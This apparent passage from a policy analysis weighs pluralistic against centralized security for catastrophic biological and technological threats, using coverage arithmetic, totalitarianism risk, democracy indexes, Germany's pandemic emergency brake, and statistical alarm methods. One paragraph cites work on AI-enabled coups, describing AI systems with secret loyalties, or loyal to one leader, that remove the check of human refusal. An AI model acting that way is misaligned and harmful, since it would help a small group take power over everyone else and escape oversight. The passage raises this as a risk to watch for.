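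| Safer software | Available for new programs | Cost of converting a million lines of old code | Share of essential services that no longer run on unsafe code |

One more measure, the number of days from detection to protection, would connect these defenses. The count starts when a new disease first appears in a sample and stops when an agreed share of people, perhaps 80 percent, have something that works against it. If infections double every four days, 100 infections become about 100,000 in 40 days but only 3,200 in 20. Earlier detection alone may not help. If sequencing finds the disease 12 days sooner but officials take 12 days longer to decide what to do, people get protection on the same date as before.

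### How gaps in coverage limit the benefit

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many people each infected person infects. Call this number $R_0$ when nobody has protection and $R_e$ when some people do. The outbreak shrinks once $R_e$ falls below 1. A drug with effectiveness $e$ and uptake $u$, together with equipment that removes a share $f$ of the virus in the places where a share $a$ of infections occur, gives roughly

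$$R_e = R_0\,(1-eu)(1-fa).$$

The calculation assumes that people mix evenly and that infections fall in proportion to the virus in the air. The table assumes a drug that is 90 percent effective with 60 percent uptake, and equipment that removes 75 percent of the virus. These figures are close to Intercept's examples and targets, but the calculation is only an illustration.

| Protection | $R_e$ if $R_0$ is 3 | $R_e$ if $R_0$ is 6 |
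|---|---|---|
| Drug only | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Air cleaning only, where half of infections occur | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Both, with air cleaning where 90 percent of infections occur | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Intercept estimates that most seasonal respiratory viruses have reproduction numbers between 1 and 3, so two partial defenses could together stop nearly all of them. For a disease twice as contagious, air cleaning would have to cover the places where about 85 percent of infections occur. By comparison, only about 40 percent of American commercial buildings have fire sprinklers.

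However good the national average is, $R_e$ is still 3 in a town where nobody takes the drug and no building has the equipment. People can also be infected during the parts of their day they spend in unprotected places. In early trials, ultraviolet lamps in schools seemed to prevent measles, but later trials failed to repeat the result. Lerner and colleagues report a later explanation, that children were infecting one another in places without lamps, such as school buses.

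### What fire safety costs

The earlier comparison with fire gives an idea of what full coverage might cost. Nielsen cites a figure for American fire safety of more than \$300 billion a year as of 2014, or over \$900 per person. That is several times the \$140 per person that Bostrom estimated for worldwide surveillance, though he was pricing equipment for people in every country, not only a rich one. Pluralistic security may well cost more than centralized security. The argument for paying more is that protections such as sprinklers can't be used to oppress people, as worldwide surveillance could.

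The \$150 million for clean air technology is one two-thousandth of a year's fire spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first figure covers a research program and the second covers a whole country's precautions, but it shows how far society is from treating infection the way it treats fire. Nielsen also mentions a half-joking observation that laboratory space for dangerous germs costs only a small multiple of San Francisco real estate, so a rich society could probably afford to protect its buildings if biological disasters became common.

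He doubts that markets will pay for this in advance. Companies invest in safety when customers quickly notice a failure, as with airplanes, but much less when the harm falls on third parties or takes years to appear. Fire codes solved a similar problem by making owners pay for precautions that also protect the neighbors. A pluralistic society might need comparable rules for air.

### Attackers who look for the gap

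Unlike fires, attackers can look for the route that nobody has defended. Suppose there are four ways to attack, three with a 1 percent chance of success and one with a 50 percent chance. The average is about 13 percent, but an informed attacker will choose the fourth and succeed half the time. Spending more on the three strong defenses won't lower that attacker's chance of success.

An attacker could also launch several threats at once. If a country's factories need 100 days to produce each new vaccine and can work on only one at a time, the third vaccine won't be ready for 300 days. This problem mainly affects defenses that respond to an attack. Air cleaning that is already running works against three airborne diseases at once, which is another reason to value it above a faster response.

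Some weapons may get past every broad defense. No filter protects a city from a nuclear explosion, and clean air does little against a disease that mosquitoes carry. Even an airborne disease could be too contagious for clean air to stop. Lerner and colleagues cite a model of measles in which unvaccinated schoolchildren protected by a combination of HEPA filters, much more ventilation and large purifiers still faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated children in ordinary classrooms.

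Defenders of pluralism reply that no single layer of defense has to be perfect. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterward. For a biological attack, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, finding the outbreak early, drawing on stocks of medicine and then improving international rules. If three layers each fail independently 10 percent of the time, an attack gets past all of them once in 1,000 attempts.

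Independence is a strong assumption, though. If power failures disable all three layers 1 percent of the time, the combined failure rate rises about elevenfold. Bengio and colleagues give an example of hidden dependence. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work.

Closing the easy routes of attack helps even when a difficult one stays open. If the remaining attack requires rare materials or a large team, fewer people can attempt it, and the police have more to look for. A society could then put those materials under central control and leave everything else pluralistic. Recovery is the weakest part of the reply because it assumes enough people survive to rebuild.

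Defensive research can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI tools for defense may speed up offense, since intruders can use the same software that repair teams use to find flaws. They cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The danger varies widely between defenses. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a cheaper air filter but could learn a lot from research on how viruses escape immunity. Governments should therefore speed up work on filters, respirators and safer programming languages first.

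Defenses may also arrive too late. Nielsen argues that AI could greatly speed up the discovery of new threats, while society-wide defenses would still depend on slow-moving institutions. If a clean-air program needs 20 years to reach most buildings, most will still be unprotected when a threat arrives in five, even if every installed lamp works.

### Results that would favor each side

A large randomized trial of air cleaning would be the most informative result in the next few years if it covered nearly all the places where participants share air and used equipment that was the right size and stayed on. If infections fell by more than half, as the Danish study hints they might, clean air would pass the field stage and the case for pluralism would become considerably stronger. If infections hardly fell, pluralists would lose their best defense against unknown airborne diseases. Another trial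 of undersized purifiers that staff switch off would provide evidence of problems with upkeep but would not support either side.

The case for pluralism gets stronger if coverage in the worst-served tenth of districts keeps moving closer to the standard, and if unannounced drills show fewer days between detecting a threat and protecting people. Testers could run such a drill by adding a harmless artificial sequence to sewage samples and timing how long officials take to respond. If coverage stalls near 40 percent, the level for fire sprinklers, while the number of people able to make a dangerous disease keeps rising, that is evidence for central control of the relevant materials and equipment.

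A credible demonstration that a cheap weapon can get past every layer of defense would be the strongest evidence for centralization. A government would still need separate evidence that a central authority could stop that weapon, because the failure of local defenses does not show that inspectors could find it.

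## Evidence that a central authority is failing or no longer needed

A government that watches only for outside threats will tend to centralize even if those threats never grow. If its one trigger has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, there is a 64 percent chance that a false alarm will put a central authority in power within 20 years. If nobody has agreed on a signal for switching back, the authority stays in power however badly it behaves, even if the threat was never real.

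### How the center can become the disaster

Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion. It could also let a ruling ideology or an intolerant majority reach into every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide. Even under a mild government, people who think everything they say is recorded might keep to safe opinions. He also warns that a world government would add a single point of failure, since a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it would rule everyone. The new rulers might then forbid political experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

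In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long a totalitarian regime could last. Such governments try to control nearly all of life to remake human behavior. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last, but Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and held power very securely while millions starved. Reform came later, in better times, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. If Caplan is right, people can't count on terrible results to bring down a bad government.

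Caplan thinks the new leaders had doubts mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off foreign contact, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people harmed by such a government would also have nowhere to go.

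Caplan estimates a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He lowers the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

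Caplan's estimate of 25 percent, spread evenly over 1,000 years of a single world government, is about 0.03 percent a year, far below the invented 2 percent used earlier. At 0.03 percent, a central authority would reduce the total risk once about 3,000 actors could cause mass casualties, instead of 200,000. But Caplan's estimate covers only tyrannies that last a millennium. A 20-year tyranny or a disastrous blunder would add to the central authority's yearly risk, so the break-even point could be much higher than 3,000.

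Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger is what it becomes later. A world government would therefore still need monitoring even if its founding constitution were good.

### Three reasons to switch back

People may want to return to pluralistic security because the threat has faded, because the central authority doesn't stop attacks, or because it abuses its power. Each reason needs its own signposts, since each calls for a different response. The table is a proposal, not an existing plan.

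| Reason | What to watch | Response | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat has faded | Cost of adequate local defense, number of able actors, results of regional trials | Return powers one at a time while local defenders train | Years |
| The center does not work | Planted tests that it misses, dangerous acts that outsiders discover first | Repair, narrow or replace it, after checking what local defenses can do | Months to years |
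| The center abuses its power | Misused powers, ignored courts, blocked elections, punished critics | Suspend the powers involved | Days |

A faded threat is hard to recognize while a central authority is successfully preventing attacks. Ten years without an attack could mean that nobody is trying any more, or that inspectors have stopped everyone who tried. Regional trials can help separate the two explanations. In a trial, one region runs its own security for a year while testers stage harmless attacks on it, and the center steps in only if the defenders fail. A region shouldn't try this while a real pandemic weapon is in circulation, because a single failure could let the disease spread to everyone else. In that case, the staged attacks would have to take place with the center's protection still in place.

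Testers can check whether a central authority works by planting harmless imitations of dangerous projects and counting how many its inspectors miss. The tests have to be realistic, and it takes thousands of them to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

Outsiders' discoveries give a second estimate. Suppose inspectors find 60 secret laboratories, and journalists working separately find 20, of which the inspectors had already found 15. This suggests that the inspectors found about three-quarters of all such laboratories, and that the total is about 80. The real total is probably higher, because both groups are likely to find the careless laboratories first.

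An ineffective central authority can be worse than none. Suppose that without it, attacks would have a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the authority itself has a 2 percent chance of causing one. It would then have to stop at least two-thirds of the attacks to be worth having. But the threat of attack remains even if the authority is failing, so if local defenses have decayed, dissolving it immediately after a bad test result could leave people with no protection.

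### Signs of abuse

Abuse of power usually has an innocent explanation available, so officials should decide beforehand what they would count and which excuses they would accept.

| Sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Powers used beyond their stated purpose | Searches and arrests unconnected with the weapon that justified them | Inspectors came across another serious crime |
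| Courts or auditors overruled | Rulings that the center has not obeyed within 30 days | An appeal is under way |
| Leadership changes blocked | Days that leaders stay beyond their terms, and candidates they exclude | A disaster struck just before the vote |
| Exit and dissent made costly | Penalties for members that ask to leave, and critics who lose jobs or licenses | The departing member has a secret weapons program |
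| Emergency terms renewed without review | Renewals with no published evidence or recorded vote | The evidence would help attackers |

One of these signs might be a misunderstanding. Two or three in the same year would be much harder to excuse.

In his history, Caplan emphasizes changes of leader. He argues that the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse under Mikhail Gorbachev if the party leadership had considered only hard-liners for the top job. A shrinking list of permitted candidates is therefore a warning even when every election takes place on time. He worries more about technologies that would prevent a reformer from ever taking over than about better surveillance, which exposes ordinary dissidents. His examples are brain scans that reveal hidden skeptics in the ruling party, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

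AI could also remove the check that human staff provide when they can refuse to take part in abuses. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group seize power without the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. They warn about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who have sole access to the strongest systems. A useful signpost for a security authority would be the share of its searches and arrests that it could carry out if its human staff refused to take part, because their refusal offers less protection as that share rises.

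### What democracy indexes can detect

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg already measures many of these abuses in countries. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts help it track over 600 attributes of government. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines measures of election quality, freedom of speech, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on leaders.

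The separate attributes can be more informative than the total. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the US legislature's constraints on the president lost a third of their value in 2025, while the electoral parts of the index stayed stable. Anyone watching only elections would have missed the change. Worldwide, freedom of expression was deteriorating in 44 countries and the quality of elections in 22, so signposts about dissent may detect trouble that election signposts miss.

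The index's main weakness is that it is slow. The report came out in March 2026 with data up to the end of 2025, so an abuse committed in January 2025 appeared in it 14 months later. Gradual decline takes longer to identify. Nord and colleagues date the start of Croatia's decline to 2012 and Cambodia's to 2015, but both joined the list of declining countries only with the 2025 data. In Cambodia, small losses each year had added up to a large one. The institute's warnings help somewhat. Of the ten countries that joined the list, four had been on the previous year's watchlist and two more had been near misses.

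By the time the index confirms a decline, it may be late to act. Of the 44 countries on the list, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies. That 54 percent is only a rough failure rate, because countries that recover leave the list, as South Korea and Mauritius just did, and eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined it only this year or last. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010. According to the index, by 2018 it had become an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds elections without meeting democratic standards.

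Recovery is possible while elections still work. In Brazil, Poland, Guatemala and Botswana, voters replaced the government before democracy broke down. Poland's level of democracy is still lower than in 2015, partly because the new government has struggled to undo some of its predecessor's changes. A central security authority could leave similar damage even if people removed it early.

News reports can provide faster signals. No global dataset of coups, evasions of term limits and attacks on courts is continuously updated, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*. Laura Mayoral and four colleagues built a monthly substitute covering more than 170 countries. Their software compares the meaning of newspaper headlines with examples of each kind of event, and people check the results. The software then estimates the risk of new events over the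 following 12 months. The team developed the detection method on news from 1989 to 2014 and tested it on later news up to October 2025, where it did better than keyword searches.

This method depends on newspapers that are free to report, but media censorship is the most common tactic among the governments on V-Dem's list, with 32 of the 44 using it. A tracker based on headlines could therefore show fewer abuses just as they were becoming more serious. Both tools also rate countries, and nobody has calibrated them for an international inspectorate or a world government.

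### Germany's emergency brake

Germany has tried an automatic rule for moving power to the center and back. In March 2021 its federal and state leaders agreed to tighten pandemic restrictions wherever infections rose too far, but several states applied the agreement loosely. In April parliament passed the "federal emergency brake", section 28b of the Infection Protection Act, which took the decision away from the states.

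The signpost was the number of new infections per 100,000 people over seven days. When a district stayed above 100 for three days in a row, federal restrictions began there two days later. They included limits on private meetings and a curfew from 10 p.m. The restrictions ended two days after the district had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row. Schools had a separate threshold of 165, above which most classroom teaching had to stop. Parliament let the law expire on June 30, 2021.

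A court ruling that comes after an emergency law has lapsed can set limits for the next emergency, but it can't serve as a trigger for ending the present one. The Federal Constitutional Court refused in May to suspend the curfew while it considered the complaints. In November it upheld the curfew, the limits on meetings and the school closures as justified in an acute danger, but the law had been out of force for almost five months.

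The evidence that the brake reduced infections is weak. National infection rates peaked within days of the law taking effect and then fell steeply. New infections usually take a week or more to show up in the statistics, so the law can't explain much of the initial decline. Vaccination, warmer weather, existing state rules and people's own caution could have contributed. An expert committee that reviewed Germany's pandemic measures in 2022 complained that poor data made it difficult to isolate the effect of any one measure. The case is much better evidence that a government can give up emergency powers on schedule than that the powers worked.

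### Hysteresis

The German rule is an example of *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold for entering an arrangement and a different one for leaving it. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 so that the boiler doesn't constantly start and stop. Germany used the same infection level in both directions but required a longer period below it to leave the arrangement than above it to enter.

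Suppose a district's infection rate on 11 successive days is 96, 104, 103, 105, 99, 102, 97, 98, 96, 95 and 94. With a single threshold of 100 and no waiting period, the restrictions would start, stop, start and stop again within a week. Under the German rule, ignoring Sundays, they would start on day 6 and end on day 13. People could plan around that, and a single day below 100 would not end the restrictions.

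The rule would transfer poorly to a permanent world authority. German health offices counted infections every day, whereas catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is little evidence about the risk. If a German district lifted restrictions too early, they could return in less than a week, but nobody could rebuild a world authority that fast. Local governments had kept their staff and most of their powers throughout, so switching back took no preparation. Germany's parliament, courts and press existed independently of the emergency, while a world authority might control all such institutions.

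The German restrictions were easier to start than to stop. That hysteresis is reasonable for a curfew with an expiry date, but a central authority that is easier to create than to remove worsens the original bias toward centralization. A slow exit makes sense when the only question is whether the threat has faded, because local defenders need time and a lull may be temporary. When the center abuses its powers, they should be quick to suspend and slow to restore. For example, disobeying one court order could lead to suspension of the power involved, and the center could regain it only after a year of clean audits.

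If a central authority can be removed quickly, attackers might stage a scandal just before they strike. This is a reason to suspend only the misused power and to keep local defenses running in the meantime. How sensitive the suspension rule should be depends on how much harm false alarms and missed alarms would do.

### Expiry clauses

If the center's powers have an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep them, rather than its critics needing one to end them.

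The benefit of an expiry clause depends on how freely members vote. Suppose a central authority has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and its members vote every year on whether to renew it. If each vote has a 90 percent chance of passing, the authority has about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before it ends. If renewal becomes a formality, with a 99 percent chance of passing, that rises to about 67 percent. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the clause's benefit because they treat the votes as independent of the authority's behavior, when an authority that is becoming dangerous is the most likely to make sure it wins them.

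Expiry is also risky if the weapon that justified the central authority still exists, because a deadlocked vote could remove everyone's protection overnight. Setting separate expiry dates for separate powers would reduce that risk, as would holding the vote early enough for local defenders to take over if renewal fails.

### When the center controls the evidence

Failure is hardest to detect when the central authority itself collects and publishes the data that would show it. The authority can present almost any figure as a success. For example, it can cite 500 foiled plots as evidence that the threat is serious and people need protection, or cite zero as evidence that its protection is working.

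The center's leaders may not know the truth either. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, since a warning about a disaster sounds like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Every inspector who missed something would have a reason to keep quiet, so a center could publish reassuring figures that its own leaders believe.

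A center's refusal to allow an outside audit is much stronger evidence of abuse than its own clean report is of honesty. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that the center is abusive. If an honest center would publish a clean report 95 percent of the time and an abusive one 90 percent of the time, a clean report lowers their estimate only to 9.5 percent. If an honest center would refuse an outside audit 5 percent of the time and an abusive one 70 percent of the time, a single refusal raises their estimate from 10 to 61 percent.

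Missing data should therefore count as a trigger. Under the founding agreement, the center's powers could lapse unless auditors it doesn't appoint confirm every month that they had full access. The center would have to keep proving that its records are open, so critics wouldn't need to prove a crime from records they can't see. Buterin's switch for AI hardware works similarly, stopping the machines when they no longer receive signatures.

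Such a rule works only if others can stop the powers without the center's consent. It could work if member states supply the inspectors, money and computing power and can withdraw them. If the center has its own police, taxes and machines, people will learn from a refused audit that something is wrong, but the refusal won't give them any way to stop it.

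## Setting thresholds when alarms can be wrong

In the earlier example, a refused audit raised the estimated chance that a central authority was abusive from 10 to 61 percent, which still left a 39 percent chance that it was honest. Evidence about attackers is just as uncertain. A *false alarm* is a trigger that fires when society doesn't need to switch, and a *missed alarm* is one that doesn't fire when society does need to. Reducing one error usually increases the other, so people have to decide how sure they must be before they act.

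Doctors make this kind of decision every day, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when the patient probably has something else, because malaria can kill quickly. But the doctor will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment does so much harm.

### The switching threshold

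Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in a 1975 paper, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Applied to security, it starts with the costs of the two errors. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the extra harm from a needless switch, and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the extra harm from failing to make a needed one. If the present arrangement will fail with probability $q$, switching has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and staying has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Switching is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means

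$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

If missing a needed switch is nine times as bad as switching needlessly, the threshold for switching is a 10 percent probability that the switch is needed. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which false alarms are four times as bad as misses, which raises the threshold to 80 percent.

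The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who acts at a threshold $t$ is treating one missed alarm as equally bad as $(1-t)/t$ false ones. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* applies this conversion to heart patients. Bostrom mentions that frightened governments might try the extreme policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. That threshold treats one missed attacker as equally bad as 99 innocent prisoners. He thinks the public would strongly support about that ratio once attackers had destroyed a few cities.

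Officials can calculate how much evidence a threshold requires using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Multiplying the starting odds of danger by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose officials start with a 2 percent probability that pluralistic security will fail, or odds of 1 to 49. Reaching a 10 percent threshold, or odds of 1 to 9, takes a likelihood ratio of $49/9$, or about 5.4, while reaching a 50 percent threshold, or even odds, takes a ratio of 49.

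| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 10 percent | To reach 50 percent | To reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 2 percent | 5.4 | 49 | 441 |
| 10 percent | Already there | 9 | 81 |

Two officials who agree about the downsides and have seen the same evidence can still disagree about switching if one started with a probability estimate of 0.1 percent and the other with 2 percent.

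The formula also requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that events to which forecasters give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds do not guarantee error rates when the probabilities are overconfident. Failures of a whole security arrangement are too rare to check calibration on them directly. Analysts can test the same forecasters on smaller questions, such as whether a new attack tool will spread within a year, but forecasters who are well calibrated on those questions may still misjudge the chance that the whole arrangement fails.

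### Why people disagree about the costs

Extinction is irreversible, and a permanent tyranny might be too. Estimating $C_{\text{false}}$ and $C_{\text{missed}}$ means comparing these two disasters, and we cannot measure how bad one is relative to the other.

Suppose a central authority would cut the chance of extinction from 50 to 5 percent if the danger is real, but might become a permanent tyranny whether or not the danger is real. The table gives the switching threshold for different estimates of how likely tyranny is and different judgments of how bad it would be. All the numbers are invented.

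| How bad permanent tyranny is | Threshold if the authority has a 5 percent chance of becoming one | If it has a 20 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth as bad as extinction | 2 percent | 9 percent |
| As bad as extinction | 11 percent | 44 percent |
| Three times as bad | 33 percent | Never switch |

Each threshold is the harm the authority would cause divided by the harm it would prevent if the danger were real. This is the same comparison as $Npc > r$, but it accounts for uncertainty about the danger. In the bottom right cell, the authority would cause more harm than it prevented even if the danger were certain.

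The difference between the two columns is factual, and historians or political scientists could in principle narrow it, but the difference between the rows is moral. Someone who ranks extinction as far worse than tyranny might argue that people might someday overthrow a tyranny but cannot recover from extinction. Someone who ranks tyranny as equally bad or worse might reply that it could make billions of people suffer for thousands of years and then end in extinction anyway.

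A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay critical of Bostrom, replies that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism and surveillance carry astronomical risks. Even so, his threshold could be very different from the essay's, because the formula depends on how bad extinction is relative to tyranny, not on how bad each is. If only extinction is infinitely bad, the slightest chance of preventing it justifies any tyranny, and if both are, the formula gives no answer. Other ways to choose, such as minimax regret (taking the action with the smallest worst-case regret) or option value (favoring whatever keeps more choices open), also require comparing the two harms.

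The harm from a wrong decision may also depend on how probable the threat is, a complication that *The threshold model revisited* includes in its medical version. Officials who set up a central authority when disaster seems almost certain may leave out safeguards in their hurry, so a false alarm would do more harm when people are surest the threat is real.

### Combining signposts

A single signpost will rarely have a likelihood ratio of 49, but several weaker ones may reach it together. If two signposts are independent, their ratios multiply, so two signposts with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9. That raises a starting probability of 2 percent to about 16 percent.

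If both signs come from the same source, like the earlier indexes that all relied on one company's reports, the second adds no information, so the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability is about 6 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, only the independent pair justifies a switch. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, by Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, includes parsimony among its criteria for choosing signposts, along with relevance, observability and completeness. A short list makes it harder to count one cause several times.

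Missing signs are also evidence. Suppose a sign appears 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. Seeing the sign triples the odds that the danger is real (0.6/0.2), and not seeing it halves them (0.4/0.8). An official who counts only the signs that appeared will overestimate the danger.

Suppose a government tracks five independent signs of this kind. It could act when any one appears, when all five do, or at some number in between.

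| Rule | Chance of firing if there is no danger | Chance of firing if there is danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 67 percent | 99 percent |
| At least three | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| At least four | 0.7 percent | 34 percent |
| All five | 0.03 percent | 8 percent |

The any-one rule would centralize two out of three safe societies, while the all-signs rule would miss more than nine in ten real dangers. The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Three signs present and two absent have a combined ratio of $3^3 \times (1/2)^2$, or 6.75. A government with a 10 percent threshold needs a ratio of 5.4, so it should act on three signs. If the two errors are equally harmful, it needs a ratio of 49 and should wait for all five signs, because four give only 40.5.

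Counting works only when the signs are about equally informative. Proof that a small group has built a mass-casualty weapon might have a likelihood ratio of 50 by itself, but a rule that required two more signs would ignore that evidence until they appeared. A weighted total avoids this by weighting each sign by the logarithm of its ratio, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios. But somebody has to estimate every weight, including those of events that have never happened, and a simple count is easier for the public to check.

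### Evidence that arrives month by month

Officials rarely receive all their evidence at once. Each month they can act, decide that all is well, or wait for more. The statistician Abraham Wald published a method for this situation in 1945, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It works as follows, using the sign from the previous example and checking for it once a month:

1. Choose acceptable error rates, for example a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of a missed one.
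2. Calculate two limits from them. The upper limit is roughly 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the lower is roughly 0.10/0.95, or 0.1.
3. Start at 1. Each month, multiply by 3 if the sign appears and by one half if it doesn't.
4. Declare danger on reaching the upper limit and safety on reaching the lower one. Between the limits, keep watching.

If the sign appears in the first month, is absent in the second and then appears three times in a row, the running total goes 3, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5, 40.5, and the test indicates danger in the fifth month. If the sign is instead absent for the first four months, the total falls to about 0.06, and the test indicates safety.

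*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the danger is real. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution throughout. Lower error rates require a longer wait, but not proportionally longer. In this example, cutting both rates to a tenth would roughly double the average wait.

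Statisticians later applied a version of the test to Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, and found that it could have helped identify him much earlier. They did this in hindsight, but it shows that the method can detect a real danger in ordinary records.

When an alarm with a 5 percent error rate goes off, the chance that it is false can be much higher than 5 percent. If the danger had a starting probability of 2 percent, a total of 40.5 raises it to about 45 percent, so the alarm is still slightly more likely to be false than true. That probability is high enough to justify acting if the threshold is 10 percent, but not if it is 50 percent.

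Wald's test also assumes that the danger was either there from the start or never there. Security can deteriorate later, after years in which everything really was fine. If officials simply kept a running total, those good years would count against the new evidence. The *cumulative-sum* method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. Each month officials update it with

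$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n),$$

where $\ell_n$ is the natural logarithm of that month's likelihood ratio. In the example, a month with the sign adds about 1.1 and a month without it subtracts about 0.7. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level.

Suppose the alarm level is 4 and two years pass without a sign. An ordinary running total would be at about −17, so it would take 19 signs in a row to raise the alarm. The CUSUM total would still be at zero, so four in a row would be enough.

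*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses artificial data to illustrate the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. After 500 observations, the average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, a change too small to see on a chart. With an alarm threshold of 2, the CUSUM method detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations is two months for a signpost measured daily, but 60 years for one measured yearly.

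Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. The table applies Xie and colleagues' approximation to the monthly sign.

| Average time between false alarms | Alarm level | Approximate delay in detecting a real change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 4.8 | 13 months |
| At least 100 years | 7.1 | 19 months |
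| At least 1,000 years | 9.4 | 25 months |

Strict alarm levels suit drastic actions, unless the danger grows very fast. A stricter level delays the alarm, and planners have to add that delay to the lead time. A danger that doubles every year would triple in 19 months. Calculating the level also depends on knowing how often the sign appears before and after the change. For a new kind of weapon, planners would have to guess how often it appears after the change.

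This version of CUSUM detects a change in only one direction. A society that wants to know when it can return to pluralistic security needs a second total that rises when signs of safety appear.

### Trigger values for a Dutch dam

In 2019 Raso and two of the same colleagues tested trigger values for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometer dam that protects the middle of the Netherlands from the sea. The law requires protection against all but a 1-in-10,000-year event. In their plan, engineers would decide around 2050 whether to change the dam. They would raise it if the yearly chance of failure reached 1 in 5,000. If the chance fell to 1 in 12,000, they could remove part of the outer core and make the dam better for wildlife.

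For each possible trigger value, the team calculated the chance of adapting needlessly and the chance of failing to adapt in time. They began with two signposts. The average rate of sea-level rise over ten years detected a faster rise very well but could hardly detect stronger storms, which also threaten the dam. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, detected both. Setting its trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 meters gave the lowest total cost of errors.

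The same signpost was much worse at showing that the dam was safer than it needed to be. No trigger value kept both errors low, partly because a change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000 is much smaller than one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Adding data from four neighboring measuring stations helped, but a noticeable risk of error remained. Similarly, a society may need better data to prove that a central authority can safely be smaller than to prove that it must be larger.

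The errors the team studied came from a computer model, and their costs were only economic. No real trigger has fired. Still, the team's method offers a test that any proposed security trigger should pass before a government adopts it. If every possible trigger value produces too many errors of one kind or the other, the government needs a better signpost or a plan that doesn't rely on one. The team also considers the choice of trigger values partly political, because the costs of acting early and acting late fall on different people.

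### Graded signals and responses

So far the choice has been all or nothing, but most governments could take smaller steps while they wait. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by their *significance level*, the chance that a trend at least as strong would appear if nothing had changed. A signal is strong below 5 percent, moderate from 5 to 15 percent, and weak from 15 to 25 percent. They expect large, long-lasting investments to need more reliable signals than preparation or research.

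Under the threshold formula, each response has its own threshold because each would do a different amount of harm if it proved needless. A needless research program wastes some money, while a needless world authority could ruin civilization. The next table adapts their grades to security, with invented thresholds. It assumes that the danger has a starting probability of 2 percent and that a real danger would set off each signal 90 percent of the time.

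| Signal | Probability of danger after it | Response | Threshold for that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (25 percent) | 7 percent | Research and better measurement | 4 percent |
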